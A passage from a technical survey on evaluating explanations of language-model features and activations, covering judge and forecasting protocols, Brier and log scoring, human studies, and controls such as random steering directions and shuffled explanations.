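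It is unclear how a description's length affects the three-way choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a judge can match a concise description more easily than a long one. But the format that usually did best joins three descriptions, which makes the text longer and also gives the judge three chances to find a match.

Most of these protocols can't fairly score a claim that a feature suppresses something. In intervention scoring, the explainer receives only the tokens that became more likely, and the scorer's sentence mentions only an "amplified amount". If amplifying a feature removed profanity from the text, the label "profanity" would become less probable and the score would fall, even if the explanation had correctly described the feature as suppressing profanity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues include negative values in their texts, but they do not distinguish the concepts a feature promotes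 from those it suppresses. DAFI's score penalises a description that gets the direction wrong.

None of the protocols requires an explanation to state the size of an effect. Matching KL divergence equalises how much the output changes overall, but a label that implies a slight shift in tone can still score as well as one that implies a complete change of subject. DAFI gives more weight to tokens with larger changes, so a description has to cover the main effects but need not give their size.

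### Checking the judges against people

Of this group, only Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked the judging of altered outputs directly against people. Three graduate students made the same three-way choice as the judge for 100 descriptions, half for Gemma-2-2B features and half for Llama-3.1-8B features. The researchers then left out one student at a time and compared how well the judge and the omitted student agreed with the other two. With an allowance of 0.15 in its favour, the judge passed this test against all three students (p = 0.03), which supports using it in place of a student. But all 100 descriptions came from the logit-lens method, so the check doesn't show whether the judge works equally well on other kinds of description.

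In a separate study, six graduate students rated how faithful three kinds of description were for 100 Gemma features. The ratings broadly followed the automatic results, and descriptions that combined inputs and outputs did best on both inputs and effects. The logit-lens descriptions did slightly worse on effects than expected from the judge's scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think people struggle to notice small changes spread across many texts, and they report that the judge outperformed the raters in the three-way choice. If people do miss such changes, agreement with their ratings is a limited standard for this task. The judge's accuracy at finding the right set is more informative, because the experimenter knows which set came from the feature.

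The human ratings in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* cover only activation-based scores. Raters judged how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages on which the features fired. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing but only 0.34 with a score that, like intervention scoring, relies on a base model's log-probabilities. That score measures the probability of a text given a label, while intervention scoring measures the reverse, so the low correlation doesn't show that intervention scoring would also agree poorly with human ratings. It is still a reason to check the scorer against people before trusting small differences in scores. Atkinson and Feucht report that in OpenAI's human comparisons, which also concerned activation-based scores, people preferred the labels that scored well.

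For DAFI, two researchers rated 40 features without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's, but the researchers rated only the description of how triggers and effects are connected. Liu and colleagues checked the output score with a second language model instead. GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with the original judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 87.1% of decisions about whether an output description passed. Chance alone would produce high agreement, because at least 215 of the 250 features in that experiment had passed. Two judges who each passed 86% of descriptions at random would agree about 76% of the time.

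## Forecasting the outcome before it is seen

A forecaster predicts the outcome before seeing any altered text, whereas a judge picks the right set of texts out of three. The forecaster can be a simulator or a human rater, and reads only the explanation, the prompt and a description of the intervention. The same forecaster also does the task without the explanation, and the explanation's score is the difference in performance.

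### The blind protocol

A test of this kind could run as follows:

1. The experimenter fixes the prompts, the interventions and a rule that turns each result into an outcome, such as "fewer than half of the lines end in 'rabbit'".
2. Someone who doesn't know the results describes each intervention in plain words.
3. The forecaster reads the prompt, the unmodified output and the description, and gives each possible outcome a probability.
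4. A fresh copy of the forecaster, or a different group of people, does the same with the explanation added.
5. The experimenter stores both sets of forecasts, and only then runs the interventions or opens the results.
6. Software scores both sets on the same items.

The forecaster must not see the altered output, the results of related interventions on the same feature, or any sign of which result the experimenter hopes for. They also should not be able to run the subject model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did not let their forecasters steer or patch, because a forecaster with those tools could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its outcome.

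The wording of the description in step 2 may hint at the result, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions without access to the outcomes. The description may also reveal the explanation. If it says "we removed the rabbit feature", the forecaster in step 3 already has the information that the label was supposed to add in step 4. Wording such as "we removed direction 4,112 at the line break" avoids this.

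The mouse edit is hard to use as a forecasting test because the intervention is made from the edited explanation. Anyone who hears that the vector came from changing "rabbit" to "mouse" can predict "mouse" without reading the verbalizer's text. One solution is to tell both forecasters about the edit and ask a question they can't answer from its wording alone, such as at which of several tokens the edit will change the rhyme.

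### Accuracy, the Brier score, the log score and skill

Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%. It treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast, so it can't show whether an explanation made someone rightly or wrongly confident. Two other scores can. If $p_i$ is the forecast probability of "yes" for item $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no, then over $N$ items

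$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Lower is better for both. Skill compares a score $S$ with the score of a reference forecaster:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative value is worse than the reference. Here is an invented case with four forecasts:

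| Forecast of "yes" | Outcome | Correct side of 50%? | Squared error | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | yes | yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | yes | yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | no | no | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.6 | yes | yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 75% | 0.275 | 0.85 |

Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the skill is $1 - 0.275/0.25 = -0.10$, even though three of the four calls were correct. The only wrong call was also the most confident, and it accounts for 0.81 of the 1.10 total squared error. Under the log score, always answering 0.5 gives 0.69, and the skill is even lower, at −0.22.

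Both scores reward honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance of "yes" is $q$ but reports $p$, the Brier score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

If an outcome has probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the derivative of the expected Brier score with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected score is lowest when $p = q$. The log score has the same property but becomes infinite if a forecaster gives 0% to something that happens. The experimenter should therefore set limits on forecasts beforehand, say 1% and 99%. With more than two outcomes, the log score is $-\ln$ of the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

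Few decoded explanations state a probability, but the log score can apply directly to those that do, without a reader to turn them into forecasts. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate flips of named, biased coins and to report each coin's bias. They scored each reported bias by the log-likelihood it assigned to the model's own flips.

The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of score. If 90% of interventions change the output, a forecaster who always says 0.9 gets a Brier score of 0.09 without reading anything. Their skill is 0.64 against a reference that always forecasts 0.5, but zero against one that always forecasts the base rate. The best reference for testing an explanation is the same forecaster without the explanation, since they already know the base rate, the prompt and whatever else can be guessed.

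Another common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" item got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" item. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. In the invented case it is 0, because the single "no" got the highest forecast.

### Forecasters with and without decoded explanations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues compared the same forecasters with and without three kinds of decoded explanation: answers from activation oracles, texts from natural language autoencoders, and labels of active sparse autoencoder features. They intervened by editing the prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effects of editing activations.

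In one item, Gemma-3-27B described the output range of the function `randomNum(max, min)` and got the upper limit wrong in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the two parameters to `a` and `b` cut the errors to 1 in 30. The forecaster read the original conversation and the proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. The test set had no borderline cases. For true claims, the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points, and for false claims, by at most 15.

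The explanations did not improve the forecasts. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 from the conversation alone, 0.810 with the oracle, 0.808 with the autoencoder's texts and 0.812 with the feature labels. GPT-5.5 did no better with the explanations. Gemini-3.1-Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.746 with the feature labels and to 0.654 with the autoencoder's texts.

The autoencoder's texts tended to move Opus towards forecasting "no effect", which lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. In one failure, Gemma had called a tool with the Twitch channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default value elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's texts were about famous streamers, and Opus concluded that changing the default would make little difference. It lowered its forecast from 0.56 to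 0.32, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

The explanations seem to lack the bridging assumption that links the edited factor to the behaviour. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the texts that Opus requested stated this causal link for only three. They usually mentioned both the factor and the behaviour but left the forecaster to guess the connection. The baseline was also strong, because the conversation often contains good clues about what a prompt edit will do. It contains fewer clues about the effect of a vector added at layer 20, so explanations may help more there.

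*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a better result for a different kind of explanation, the reasons that models give for their own answers. These explanations raised forecasters' accuracy by 3.8% to 10.8% and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. They come from the model's ordinary output, not its activations, but the result shows that comparing forecasts made with and without explanations can detect a benefit.

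### Models trained to forecast patching

Li and colleagues train a language model to predict the result of an activation patch in a sentence. That sentence is both the explanation and the forecast, so they don't need a separate reader to derive the forecast.

The prompts are factual sentences like the Paris and Rome pair, followed by a short list of permitted answers. Each patch covers one token and a quarter of the model's layers. The forecasting model gets the prompt, the token, the layers and the patched vector, which the software inserts among the forecasting model's input embeddings as if it were a word. It then predicts whether the output will stay the same or change, and if it will change, to which answer. Most patches would have left the output unchanged, so the researchers sampled roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged outcomes.

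They report three metrics. "Has-changed F1" measures how well the model predicts whether the output changes, averaging the F1 scores for "changed" and "unchanged". "Content match" is the percentage of cases in which it names the right final output. "Exact match" requires both parts to be right. The subject model here is Qwen3-8B:

| Forecasting model | Exact match | Has-changed F1 | Content match |
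|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the patched vector | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |

Training clearly improves prediction, although the untrained model is a weak baseline. Random guessing would give a has-changed F1 of about 50 on balanced data. Each trained model also predicts its own outcomes better than the other trained model does. With Llama as the subject, for example, Llama's exact match is 48.6 and Qwen's is 41.7. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can.

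The second row of the table weakens that interpretation. Qwen scores 59.9 without the patched vector, still above Llama's 54.1 with it. Most of Qwen's lead therefore doesn't depend on the activation it is supposed to explain. Qwen may just be better at predicting how a Qwen model answers such questions.

The location of a patch also helps predict its outcome. In Llama, patching the last token of the sentence's subject in the first eight layers changed the answer in 449 of 478 test cases. A forecaster can learn regularities like this without understanding any particular activation. A test of explanations should therefore give forecasters the same practice and tell them the layer, token and strength of the intervention, whether or not they see the explanation.

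In a separate task, Li and colleagues trained models to predict what happens when someone removes a hint from a multiple-choice question. Qwen's exact-match score was 83.4 for predicting its own answers, and Llama's was 58.1 for predicting Qwen's. These results concern prompt edits, so they don't show how well models predict the effects of changing activations. Even for prompt edits, the evidence that a model predicts itself better than another model can is mixed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on identical data about each model's behaviour.

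Using a trained copy of the subject model as the forecaster carries another risk, because training can change the copy's behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to predict the effect of removing a cue from the prompt, using labels from earlier versions of the models and keeping the models' behaviour close to the original. When a trained model's behaviour on the multiple-choice task had still drifted from those labels, its predictions matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases. This is desirable if the model is meant to explain itself, but it would be an error if the model is meant to forecast the original. Patches that shifted the trained model's answers also tended to shift its predictions about those answers (a correlation of 0.89 across patch positions). A subject model that forecasts its own outcome should therefore write the forecast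 in an unmodified run.

### How confident the explanation should be

A forecaster who gives probabilities has to decide how far to trust the explanation. Let $c$ be the probability that the explanation is true, $p_1$ the probability of the outcome if it is true, and $p_0$ the probability if it is false. The forecast should then be

$$p = c\,p_1 + (1-c)\,p_0$$

In an invented example, the outcome has probability $p_1 = 0.8$ if the explanation is true and $p_0 = 0.3$ if it is false. An explanation that is 60% likely to be true leads to a forecast of 0.60. If the explanation is presented with 100% confidence and the forecaster believes it, the forecast rises to 0.80, and the Brier and log scores penalise this overconfidence. Doubt about the bridging assumption is separate and belongs in $p_1$.

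Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of getting a confidence from an activation oracle. They reused the secret-word task, in which the oracle must name a word that another model only hints at. With 20 words, 100 prompts for the hinting model and three questions for the oracle, they had 6,000 samples for each of four oracles. The table gives the results for the Qwen3-8B oracle:

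| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 64.6% | 0.078 | 0.940 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 40.2% | 0.057 | 0.829 |
| Probability of the answer the oracle wrote | 41.4% | 0.255 | 0.840 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked for its confidence | 41.4% | 0.425 | 0.812 |
| A number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 41.4% | 0.582 | 0.516 |

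To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A method can do well on this measure by assigning every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, so AUROC is needed too.

The confidence number that the oracles wrote was near or below chance at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.53 across the four oracles. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Scoring the candidate words best separated right from wrong answers on every oracle, with AUROCs of 0.92 or more, but it requires a list of possible answers. When there is no such list, Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling 20 answers and counting how many agree.

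The third row shows why skill is also worth calculating. The probability of the written answer ranks answers well, but its Brier score is 0.246. Always stating 41.4% would give 0.243, so the probability's skill is about −0.01, compared with 0.32 for agreement among samples. Rescaling on labelled examples can correct the probability because the order is already good, but no comparable method can correct the written number.

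A forecast test should sample the oracle repeatedly and ignore any confidence it states. If 14 of 20 answers about the line break mention a rabbit, 70% is a reasonable starting value for $c$. It is only a starting value because the secret-word task has one right answer from a known list, while most claims about a model's plans do not. The answers may also agree because the oracle makes the same mistake every time.

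### What people can predict

Studies in which people forecast the result of changing a language model's activations are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from studies of image networks and studies that changed the question given to a model, and in both cases explanations helped people little.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested 323 online participants on units of an image-recognition network. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. The explanation was a set of nine pictures that strongly activated the unit. Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic pictures made to activate the unit, and 60% of the time with no pictures. A simple rule,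 choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered, was right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

The explanations therefore helped, but by less than the raw 67% suggests. This experiment changed the input and measured one unit, so it tested whether people understood what triggers the unit. A claim about effects in a language model could be easier or harder to use.

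Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants first saw only its answer to a related question, then its explanation of that answer as well. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If they had given probabilities, their Brier score might well have worsened. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), an image study with 1,150 participants, also found that people were worse at predicting a classifier with an uninformative explanation than with none.

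### Designing the human task

People can act as forecasters or as judges. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) reports that how plausible people find an explanation does not correlate with how well it lets them predict the model's behavior, so a judge's high rating cannot replace a good forecast. Judges are still useful after the experiment for matching free text to an outcome. They should do this without knowing the forecast, the explanation, or whether the text came from a modified run.

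A forced choice between stated outcomes is easiest for forecasters to answer and has a known chance level. A scale adds information about confidence, but "somewhat confident" is not a probability and can't go into a Brier score, so it is better to ask for a percentage. Judges who rate on a scale need each point defined, and there shouldn't be too many points. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cut an eleven-point activation scale to three levels because explaining and simulating two neurons took participants 25 minutes on average.

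The instructions should require no knowledge of neural networks. Zimmermann and colleagues told participants that a machine "favoured" certain images and never mentioned activations. Participants repeated short practice rounds until they got every item right, and received no feedback after that. For language models, the instructions should also stress that forecasters are predicting what the model will write, not the right answer, because those who forget this will do badly whenever the model is wrong.

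Online studies attract careless raters, so Zimmermann and colleagues mixed three obvious items into the 18 real ones and fixed their exclusion rules before collecting data. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) instead excluded 17 of 191 participants for performing significantly below chance. Removing the lowest scorers raises the average, so obvious check items are the safer method.

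Each person should preferably see only one condition, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' study. Hong and Roth's participants did the task first without the explanation and then with it, so some of their small gain could have come from a second look at the task. If there are too few people for separate groups, this order is better than the reverse, because people who had just read the explanation would still remember it when doing the task without it.

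Several people should rate each item, and the report of the results should say how far they agreed beyond chance. For two raters, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose that two judges each accept 80% of items and agree on 80%. Chance agreement would be $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so kappa is only 0.375. Zimmermann and colleagues had five people per set of images and found average pairwise kappas of up to 0.40. With more than two raters, one can average over pairs as they did, or use Fleiss' kappa, a version for larger groups.

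When two judges disagree about what an output says, a third who can't see their verdicts can decide. Frequent disagreement means the outcome needs a clearer definition. Disagreement between forecasters is real uncertainty, so it is better to average their probabilities than to make them agree. The Brier score of the averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores. If two people say 0.9 and 0.5 and the answer is no, their scores average 0.53, while the averaged forecast of 0.7 scores 0.49. Several forecasts on one item still count as one item when calculating intervals.

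### People or simulators

Simulators are much cheaper than human participants and can forecast thousands of items with and without each explanation. The participants in *Unlocking Feature Visualization* earned $1.40 for about seven minutes, or $12 an hour, and Zimmermann and colleagues needed more than 81 hours of participants' time for about 24,000 trials. Those were quick decisions about pictures, and reading a prompt and several paragraphs of explanation would take much longer.

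Prior knowledge is a problem for both human experts and simulators, but it is harder to deal with in simulators, which may have read about the experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues described the rhyming behaviour from the natural language autoencoder paper to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked each for five hypotheses. Opus 4.1 listed planning ahead among its first three in 8 of 10 samples, and Opus 4.5 did so in all 10. Neither model could have read that paper, though they may have known the 2025 result on the same couplet. The rabbit couplet is therefore a poor test item for a current simulator, which could forecast the outcome without any explanation. Human experts also bring expectations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to specialists in other fields.

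Unlike people, a simulator can repeat its forecasts under identical conditions. But one simulator's results may not carry over to another, as Gemini's losses with the autoencoder's texts show. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model, about 15 for a stronger one, and two for people. The models could decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from answering more often. Their answers matched people's only about 60% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%.

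If a simulator predicts outcomes better when given an explanation, that is weak evidence that people would too. If the explanations are meant for human auditors, the experimenter can test simulators on every item and people on a random subset, with the same instructions and scoring. If they are meant for an automated pipeline, the relevant forecaster is the model that will read them, and the experimenter should report its exact version.

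## Control conditions with random directions and shuffled explanations

An explanation may improve a forecaster's predictions even if it is wrong about the activation. It might only repeat what the prompt was about, or the intervention might be so disruptive that almost any push would have produced the predicted result. Each control changes only one part of the test. If the score stays high, that part cannot be the reason for the high score.

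| Control | Rival account of a good score | How to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Any push of that size has the same effect. | Replace the direction with a random one of equal length or KL divergence. |
| Unrelated feature | Any direction that the model really uses has the same effect. | Steer with a different feature from the same layer. |
| Shuffled explanation | Any plausible sentence helps the forecaster. | Give the forecaster the explanation of another activation or feature. |
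| Random autoencoder | The labelling method gets good scores for any set of directions. | Label and score the features of an autoencoder with random weights. |
| No explanation | The description of the intervention is enough. | Leave out the explanation. |
| Prompt alone | The prompt gives the outcome away. | Leave out the description of the intervention too. |
| Forecast without language | A formula does as well as a sentence. | Predict the outcome from the model's activations and weights. |

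### Random directions

In the simplest control, the experimenter draws every number in a vector from a normal distribution, which makes the draw isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. The experimenter then scales the vector to match the real push. Matching its length tests whether any vector of that length would have the same effect, while matching its KL divergence on neutral text tests whether anything that disturbs the output this much would.

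Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why the second match is fairer. Let $S$ be the score that the push should change, such as the log-odds of the forecast answer. If $g$ is the gradient of $S$, a small push $s\,v$ changes the score by about $s\,(g \cdot v)$. Fixing the KL divergence at $\kappa$ also fixes $s$, so the change becomes

$$s\,(g \cdot v) \approx (g \cdot v)\,\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{v^\top F v}}$$

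where $F$ is again the Fisher information. Two directions with the same $\kappa$ disturb the output equally, so they differ only in how well they are aimed at the score. Directions of equal length could also differ in how much they disturb the output.

*How Far Can You Steer?* uses both kinds of match on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each steering direction is the average difference between activations on answers that show a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and activations on answers that show the opposite. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. Random directions changed that probability by close to zero on average, whether they were matched on length or on KL divergence.

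The effects of random directions can average near zero even when individual effects are large, because a random draw is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the effects can cancel out. The experimenter should also count how many individual controls do as well as the real direction.

A single random direction can be misleading too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from an outcome labelled "social". At one strength, the only random direction in the study lowered the rate of that outcome by 6.6 percentage points. Steering towards the outcome raised the rate by 23.7 points relative to this control, and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Relative to no steering, the changes would be about +17 and −24 points, so the choice of baseline determines which effect looks stronger.

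Several draws with published random seeds reduce this problem. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five, and its main standardised effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 across them.

### Random directions that resemble real ones

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so an isotropic random direction is a weak control. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) instead uses real activations from other texts, or random vectors with the same covariance as real ones. It also identifies a flaw in an earlier baseline, which pushes an activation towards a different one. This subtracts part of the original activation, which makes the output change more. A fairer control adds the difference between two other activations, which does not depend on the original.

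Luo and colleagues compared three families of controls in Qwen3-14B. The real direction made the model less sycophantic, and it moved their score by 4.23 on average. They drew 320 directions of each kind and matched them all on KL divergence:

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that beat the real direction | Draws with a cosine of 0.5 or more to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
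| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Real construction with shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

Even the isotropic directions moved the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the real direction's effect. Comparing the real direction only with no steering would have meant attributing that part of the effect to the specific direction too.

For the third family, Luo and colleagues repeated the construction of the real direction but randomly swapped which answer in each pair counted as sycophantic. This keeps the same texts and the same calculation, so it seems to be the ideal control. But many of the shuffled directions were close to the real one. To see why, suppose that every pair of answers had exactly the same difference in activations. Swapping some pairs would make the average shorter, or reverse it, but it would still lie on the same line, and scaling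 it up would restore the original push. In general, if $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the real direction with length one, the standard deviation of the cosine between shuffled and real directions is approximately

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i\,(d_i^\top u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i\,\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

where rms is the root mean square over all pairs. Here $A$ was 0.61 and the measured value was 0.58. Using more pairs does not automatically lower it.

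All four shuffled directions that beat the real one had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. These four were enough to fail the preregistered test, and Luo and colleagues accepted that result. But it is hard to call the four directions unrelated to the real one, so studies that use shuffled labels should report the cosines with the result.

The same data limit what we can conclude when a direction beats isotropic controls. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real one still had 73% of its effect. So a direction can beat every random control even though many other directions, which might deserve quite different labels, would do nearly as well.

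### Unrelated features

A harder control uses a direction known to affect the model but not described by the explanation. For a sparse autoencoder latent, the experimenter can pick another latent from the same layer with a similar firing rate and steer both to the same KL divergence.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards around 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or asking for clarification, and had a judge score the output on 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, and the median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the median leaves out pairs without a significant effect, but the gap is still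 very large.

Choosing features with a low cosine similarity doesn't ensure that they are unrelated. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the size of the cosine between two behaviours' directions had almost no correlation (0.04) with how strongly steering one affected the other. It is safer to use several unrelated features and report each result.

### Ranking an effect among 100 controls

With many controls, the experimenter can rank the real direction among them. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this for language models that judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text, at the token where the answer forms. Laubrock pushed the activation both ways along each direction $v$ and calculated

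$$E(v) = \frac{\Delta(+v) - \Delta(-v)}{2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the log-odds of answering "AI". If both pushes lower the log-odds by the same amount, $E$ is zero, so general disruption cancels out.

Of the 100 controls, 50 were random directions within the 20 main directions of variation, and the other 50 were differences between random halves of the texts of each kind. Every direction was ranked by the absolute size of $E$. Its p-value was its rank divided by 101, so the p-value can't fall below 1/101.

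Laubrock ran the controls at two sizes. Norm-matched controls had the same length as the real push. Scale-matched controls, like the real push, moved the activation by two standard deviations of its natural variation along the direction being pushed. Scale-matched controls are fairer here because the norm-matched ones pushed activations far outside their usual range in some models.

The ranking shows why an effect's raw size can mislead. On newspaper texts, pushing Gemma 3 4B towards "AI" at layer 28 changed the log-odds by −2.00 nats, but about a quarter of the scale-matched controls changed them by at least as much. In Qwen3 8B, the change at layer 24 was only −0.43 nats, yet just two controls matched it.

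The direction stood out from both kinds of control in six of 17 combinations of model, text type and layer. In all six, pushing towards "AI" made the model answer "human" more often. An explanation that the direction separates AI texts from human ones would have been correct, but the obvious prediction from it, that pushing towards "AI" would produce more "AI" answers, would have been wrong.

Laubrock also included a positive control, the direction along which the model's own answers varied. It beat the norm-matched controls in 21 of 25 combinations, which included other tasks, but beat the scale-matched controls in only 16. Where the positive control fails, the test may be too weak to detect a direction that matters. The six reversed results have a separate limitation because Laubrock steered at the token where the answer forms, along a difference measured at that token. Steering was therefore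 bound to reproduce roughly the difference already visible in the unsteered answers.

### When random steering works just as well

In one experiment with an AI agent, the real direction had no advantage over the controls. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid, collect a key and unlock a door. At each step it reasoned and then chose one of four moves. A probe on the last 12 reasoning tokens predicted how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

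The researchers then modified those tokens by adding a direction associated with a particular move. The model switched to the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same length. Without this control, the result might have looked like a weak but real effect.

Replacing the whole 12-token state with one from another decision worked better and led to the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Skipping a single attention or MLP block changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases, but this intervention has no intended move. If the score had counted any change as a success, skipping a block would have looked like the best way to control the model. Okcu and colleagues had no steering direction that was known to work in this model, so they don't rule out that the model uses the information at those tokens.

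### Shuffled explanations

Shuffling the explanations tests whether their content matters, which random directions do not test. The experimenter keeps the real intervention and its outcome but always gives the forecaster a different item's explanation. The substitute should come from the same method and be of similar length, because otherwise the forecaster might respond to its style.

How hard the shuffled-explanation control is to beat depends on where the substitute explanations come from. If explanations are shuffled freely across features, a feature about war could get a label about pizza. The forecaster might ignore that label because it has nothing to do with the prompt, so beating this control rules out little more than the possibility that any fluent sentence would help.

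Shuffling labels within each layer is a stricter control. Scores rise in later layers, so if labels were shuffled across layers, part of the gap between real and shuffled labels might only reflect a difference between layers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* shuffles labels separately for each layer and each KL value.

Swapping labels between similar features is an even harder test. For example, a feature labelled "pizza toppings" might get the label "Italian restaurants". The experimenter can find such pairs by comparing the features' directions or the wording of their labels. If intervening on either feature has the same outcome, both labels may lead to the right forecast, and the experimenter learns nothing from the swap. The experimenter should therefore count only pairs with different outcomes, and choose them by a rule that doesn't depend on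 the forecasts.

A good substitute for a verbalizer's text is the text it produces for another token of the same prompt. Both texts will probably mention the same topic, so the forecaster can predict better with the original only if it contains something specific to its activation. The hardest substitute is the original with one claim changed. In the reconstruction line-up described earlier, the original won every comparison with descriptions of other activations, but only 60% of comparisons with versions of itself that contained one false claim.

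### Random autoencoders and missing information

A labelling method might find a plausible pattern in anything. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* tests for this with a random autoencoder, whose features go through the same labelling and scoring as the real ones. The random features scored poorly. At each token, only the 50 most active features keep their values, about as many as in the trained autoencoders for Gemma. Without this limit, almost every feature would be active everywhere, and the usual method of sampling texts would not work.

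The last two controls withhold information from the forecaster. In the no-explanation condition, which is the baseline from the blind protocol, the forecaster still reads a description of the intervention. In the prompt-alone condition, the forecaster doesn't learn which intervention took place. If accuracy is the same in both conditions, the description didn't reveal the answer, but if accuracy is much higher with the description, its wording may have revealed it.

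The experiment needs one control with shuffled explanations and another with no explanation, because a wrong explanation can make forecasts less accurate than having none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters are right 62% of the time with the true explanation, 45% with a shuffled one and 58% with none. Accuracy is 17 points higher with the true explanation than with a shuffled one, but only 4 points higher than with none. The other 13 points are the accuracy forecasters lost when shuffled explanations misled them.

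### A two-by-two design

The two main controls are most informative in combination. In this invented example, forecasters choose among three outcomes, so guessing would be right a third of the time:

| | True explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True direction | 62% | 45% |
| Random direction | 41% | 40% |

In the bottom row, forecasters read the same explanations and predict the effect of a random push with the same KL divergence. They don't know which row an item belongs to.

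It would be tempting to report that the explanations beat chance by 29 points. But forecasters with neither the right direction nor the right explanation already beat chance by 7 points, perhaps because the prompt makes some outcomes more likely. Outcomes of the true direction are another 5 points easier to predict even with a shuffled explanation (45% against 40%). The true explanation adds 1 point even when the push is random (41% against 40%). What remains depends on pairing the right explanation with the right direction:

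$$(62 - 45) - (41 - 40) = 16 \text{ points}$$

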